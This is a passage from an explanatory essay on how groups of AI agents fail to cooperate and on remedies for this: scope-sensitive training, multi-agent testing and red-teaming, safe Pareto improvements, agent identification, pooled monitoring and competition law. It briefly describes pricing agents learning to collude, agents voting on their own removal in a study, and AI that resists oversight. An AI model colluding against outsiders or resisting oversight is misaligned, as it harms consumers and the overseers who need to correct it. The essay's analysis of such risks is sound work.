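The two positions are closer than they appear. Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, and Critch wanted more newcomers to work on cooperation but didn't want alignment researchers to change fields. Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. If it means that a system protects its principal from every bad outcome it could foresee and prevent, then aligned systems would avoid many cooperation failures by definition. But a developer couldn't establish that kind of alignment by testing one system with one user, because the outcome depends on what everyone else's systems do.

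In a related criticism, *Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) argues that current designers overlook the other agents an agent will meet, and that conflicting incentives or incompatible designs can lead to poor results for society. Bariach and Law likewise argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (November 2026) that making models behave well one at a time isn't enough, because the safety of agents that work together will depend on the world they share.

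Alignment would probably help most in the situation Shulman describes, where a few powerful parties all face disaster and know it. It should help less where thousands of people each have to give something up. It offers little protection to people who have no part in the decision, such as tenants whose landlords share pricing software, even if the software does exactly what every landlord wants.

### Asking what happens if every copy does the same

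One remedy is to train models to be scope-sensitive, so that they consider how many copies of them are giving the same advice. This could address crowding and correlated errors. It could also help in social dilemmas if the copies on all sides reason the same way.

Developers have begun to mention the issue in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, notes that all copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes add up. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and look for the best reply to all of them. This exercise comes close to scope sensitivity, but it is mainly used to decide how to answer requests that a few people might misuse. It would not flag a million harmless questions about where to eat lunch,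 even if every answer named the same park.

OpenAI's Model Spec has been more cautious about asking a model to serve society. Versions from 2025 told the model to consider the benefit of humanity when interpreting its rules, but never to act directly for that purpose unless instructed to. This protects users from an AI that secretly works for a cause, but it also makes it harder for an AI adviser to give a driver a slightly worse route for the sake of others.

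The evidence that such training would work is weak. The reminder that made the fish in GovSim's lake last longer also included the sustainable catch. The better routes in Google's experiment came from a central program, not from a model reasoning about its copies.

A developer's size matters too. Suppose a company's agents always cooperate in the original prisoner's dilemma, while everyone else's agents always defect. The company's agents get 3 when they meet each other and 0 otherwise. If they defected instead, they would always get 1. The company's customers as a group therefore do better with cooperative agents only if more than a third of the agents they meet come from the same company. A market leader might have a large enough share, but a small developer would be giving its customers a worse agent. Each of the leader's customers would still do better with an agent that defected while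 the company's other agents cooperated.

### Testing agents together

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a hypothetical crisis in July 2028. A bug at a large internet provider leads thousands of companies' agents to rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other providers mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock customers out. Companies switch to their own servers, and the extra demand for electricity prompts the power companies' agents to impose blackouts. Each agent might pass a test on its own, because the trouble arises only when the agents interact.

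The article suggests that developers should test how different models interact and publish the results, much as they already publish reports on single models. Such tests could reveal miscoordination, conflict and collusion before release. Companies may be reluctant to share what is needed for this, so governments might have to encourage or demand the tests.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes this kind of work among its priorities for AI agents in the economy. It calls for *multi-agent red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a group of agents fail, and makes "multi-agent stability" one of ten principles for managing agents. But it also says that practices for multi-agent systems are less mature than others. Its summary singles out three priorities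 as critical: misuse, models that anyone can download, and AI that resists oversight.

There are too many combinations of models and instructions to test them all. Ten models can form 45 pairs and 252 groups of five, and each group can be given different instructions. Even one sentence in a prompt changed how often Rehm's agents voted for their own removal. Group tests are therefore better at finding failures than at ruling them out. They have found many failures in simulations, but researchers don't yet know how well those results predict what agents do after release.

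### Commitments and cheaper conflict

Binding agreements address social dilemmas directly, because they change what each side gains by defecting. Contracts worked best among the arrangements Tewolde and colleagues tested. Outside a simulation, someone must be able to detect a breach and collect the penalty. The parties must also be able to agree on terms, and the owners in the valley could not.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* describes how parties who can't agree on who gets what can still change their delegates' instructions so that nobody ends up worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a *safe Pareto improvement*, and the parties can make one without predicting who would have won under the old instructions.

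For example, each peach trader can send a tough delegate, which insists on $8,000 of the $10,000, or a flexible one. Suppose a juice factory offers to buy the peaches for $5,000 after a deadlock, which gives each trader $2,500. The offer seems to help both traders, but it removes the reason to give way. A trader who faces a tough delegate now gets $2,500 by being tough too and only $2,000 by giving way. Being tough is therefore better whatever the other trader does, so every shipment is sold to the factory.

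The traders can avoid this if they let their delegates decide how tough to be and commit them to choosing exactly as they would if a deadlock still destroyed the peaches.

| Arrangement | Deadlocks | Each trader's average |
|---|---|---|
| A deadlock destroys the peaches | 36% | $3,200 |
| The factory buys them, and the traders take this into account | 100% | $2,500 |
| The factory buys them, but the delegates bargain as if it would not | 36% | $4,100 |

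The delegates make the same choices in the last row as in the first, so the only change is that a deadlock pays each trader $2,500 instead of nothing. This adds 36% of $2,500, or $900, to the average.

The arrangement is fragile, however, because a trader can cheat. If one trader secretly orders its delegate to be tough every time while the other keeps to the deal, the cheat averages $4,700. Both sides therefore need to verify the delegates' instructions and prevent later changes. The case for safe Pareto improvements is so far mainly mathematical, and agents can't yet reliably read one another's code. The idea could matter a great deal in serious conflicts, where it might replace a war with a limited loss, the equivalent of selling peaches at a discount.

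### Names and records for agents

An agent that can disappear and return under another name has little reason to keep its promises. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* suggests a universal identification system for agents, similar to the addresses computers use on the internet. Casper and Mindermann call for ways to identify and authenticate agents so people can trace their actions. They include traceable identity and auditability among the ten principles.

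Restaurants could solve the problem of the booked-out town by identifying the diner behind each assistant and sharing a list of bookings. They could then limit each party to one table, so the 100 parties would take 100 of the 200 tables. The assistants would not have to become less loyal to their diners, because the rule would stop them from booking the extra tables that caused the harm.

This needs a standard that rival companies accept and that agents can't easily forge. Reid and colleagues list identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

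Records of past conduct may help less than expected, since reputation had only a weak effect on the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested. People often cooperate less when they know they are dealing with AI, so an identification system that reveals this could reduce goodwill somewhat. Identification would still help enforce rules and trace harm, even if it did little for trust.

### Monitoring across companies

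Pooled monitoring would address hidden failures, like the one in the river valley, by combining totals from several companies, which could keep their own numbers private. Each company splits its count into random positive and negative pieces that add up to it, and sends one piece to each of the others. Every company then adds up the pieces it holds and publishes the result. The published results add up to the true total, but none of them reveals any company's count.

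The companies would still have to decide what to count and find out how things turned out for people, which chat records rarely show. A public body might need to run the system, since no company benefits much from discovering a small harm that its rivals also cause.

Casper and Mindermann list monitoring groups of deployed agents as a priority for detecting coordinated cyberattacks. They also recommend shared reporting of serious cyber incidents. The same channels could later carry information about cooperation failures. So far, the evidence that monitoring can find small social effects comes from work at single companies, such as Google's routing experiment, and from public records, such as German petrol prices.

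### Competition law

Competition law addresses collusion, and it's the only one of these remedies that already has courts and penalties to enforce it. It is best suited to a shared adviser that pools confidential data, because investigators can look for contracts and data transfers. It's too early to say whether RealPage's settlement and the new laws in New York and California will lower rents.

The law is less suited to the petrol stations. In the United States and the European Union, the ban on price-fixing mainly covers agreements and other forms of coordination between competitors. Two sellers who independently decide to charge a high price have usually broken no law. If two pricing agents separately learn that undercutting leads to a price war, there may be no agreement between them.

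A columnist in Mint's *Agentic AI can run amok* recalls predicting nine years earlier that profit-maximising algorithms would learn to collude and that the law couldn't deal with them. The columnist now thinks the legal doctrine may instead apply too broadly, and calls for records of who deployed which agents. Both worries are reasonable, because a lenient rule would let owners profit from collusion they left to their software, while a strict one might punish a shopkeeper who only asked an agent to maximise profit. Records would show what instructions each owner gave and whether prices rose only after competitors had adopted similar agents, though they wouldn't settle who deserves blame.

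### Where the remedies clash

Almost everything that helps agents cooperate also helps them collude. The contracts that help two players escape a prisoner's dilemma would also let two petrol stations keep their prices high. Robots can use a random signal to decide whose turn it is to pass, and two builders could use one to decide who wins a council contract while the other bids too high. Whether better coordination is good depends on who is outside the agreement, and an agent that works for the insiders may have no reason to consider them. Jurcys and Fenwick therefore propose supervising their bargaining agents through legal rules, technical protocols and institutions that can intervene before and after agents miscoordinate, fight or collude.

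Publishing data has a similar drawback. Germany's fuel price database let researchers discover that margins had risen, but it also let rival stations follow each other's prices. Those who run pooled monitoring should therefore publish coarse totals after a delay, though crises would then take longer to detect.

Competition law can also hinder safety. Critch mentioned it as one reason company boards might fail to agree to slow down, since regulators are suspicious of competitors who jointly decide to offer less. A government rule that binds all the companies avoids this problem, but it takes longer to adopt and may not apply in other countries.

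The hardest conflict is between loyalty to a user and service to everyone else. An app that sends a driver down the slow highway for the common good serves that driver less well, and the driver can replace it with one that doesn't. But loyalty is a problem here only because the side road is free. Suppose each of the 500 drivers on the side road pays a toll worth 15 minutes of their time, and each of the 500 on the highway receives the same amount. The side road then takes 30 minutes plus a toll worth 15, and the highway takes 60 minutes minus a payment worth 15. Both come to the equivalent of 45 minutes, which is 15 minutes better than the original jam, and no driver gains by switching. An app that served only its own user would now give advice that suits the whole city. The scheme needs an authority that can charge every driver, whichever app they use, and it has to allow for 15 minutes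 being worth more money to some drivers than to others.
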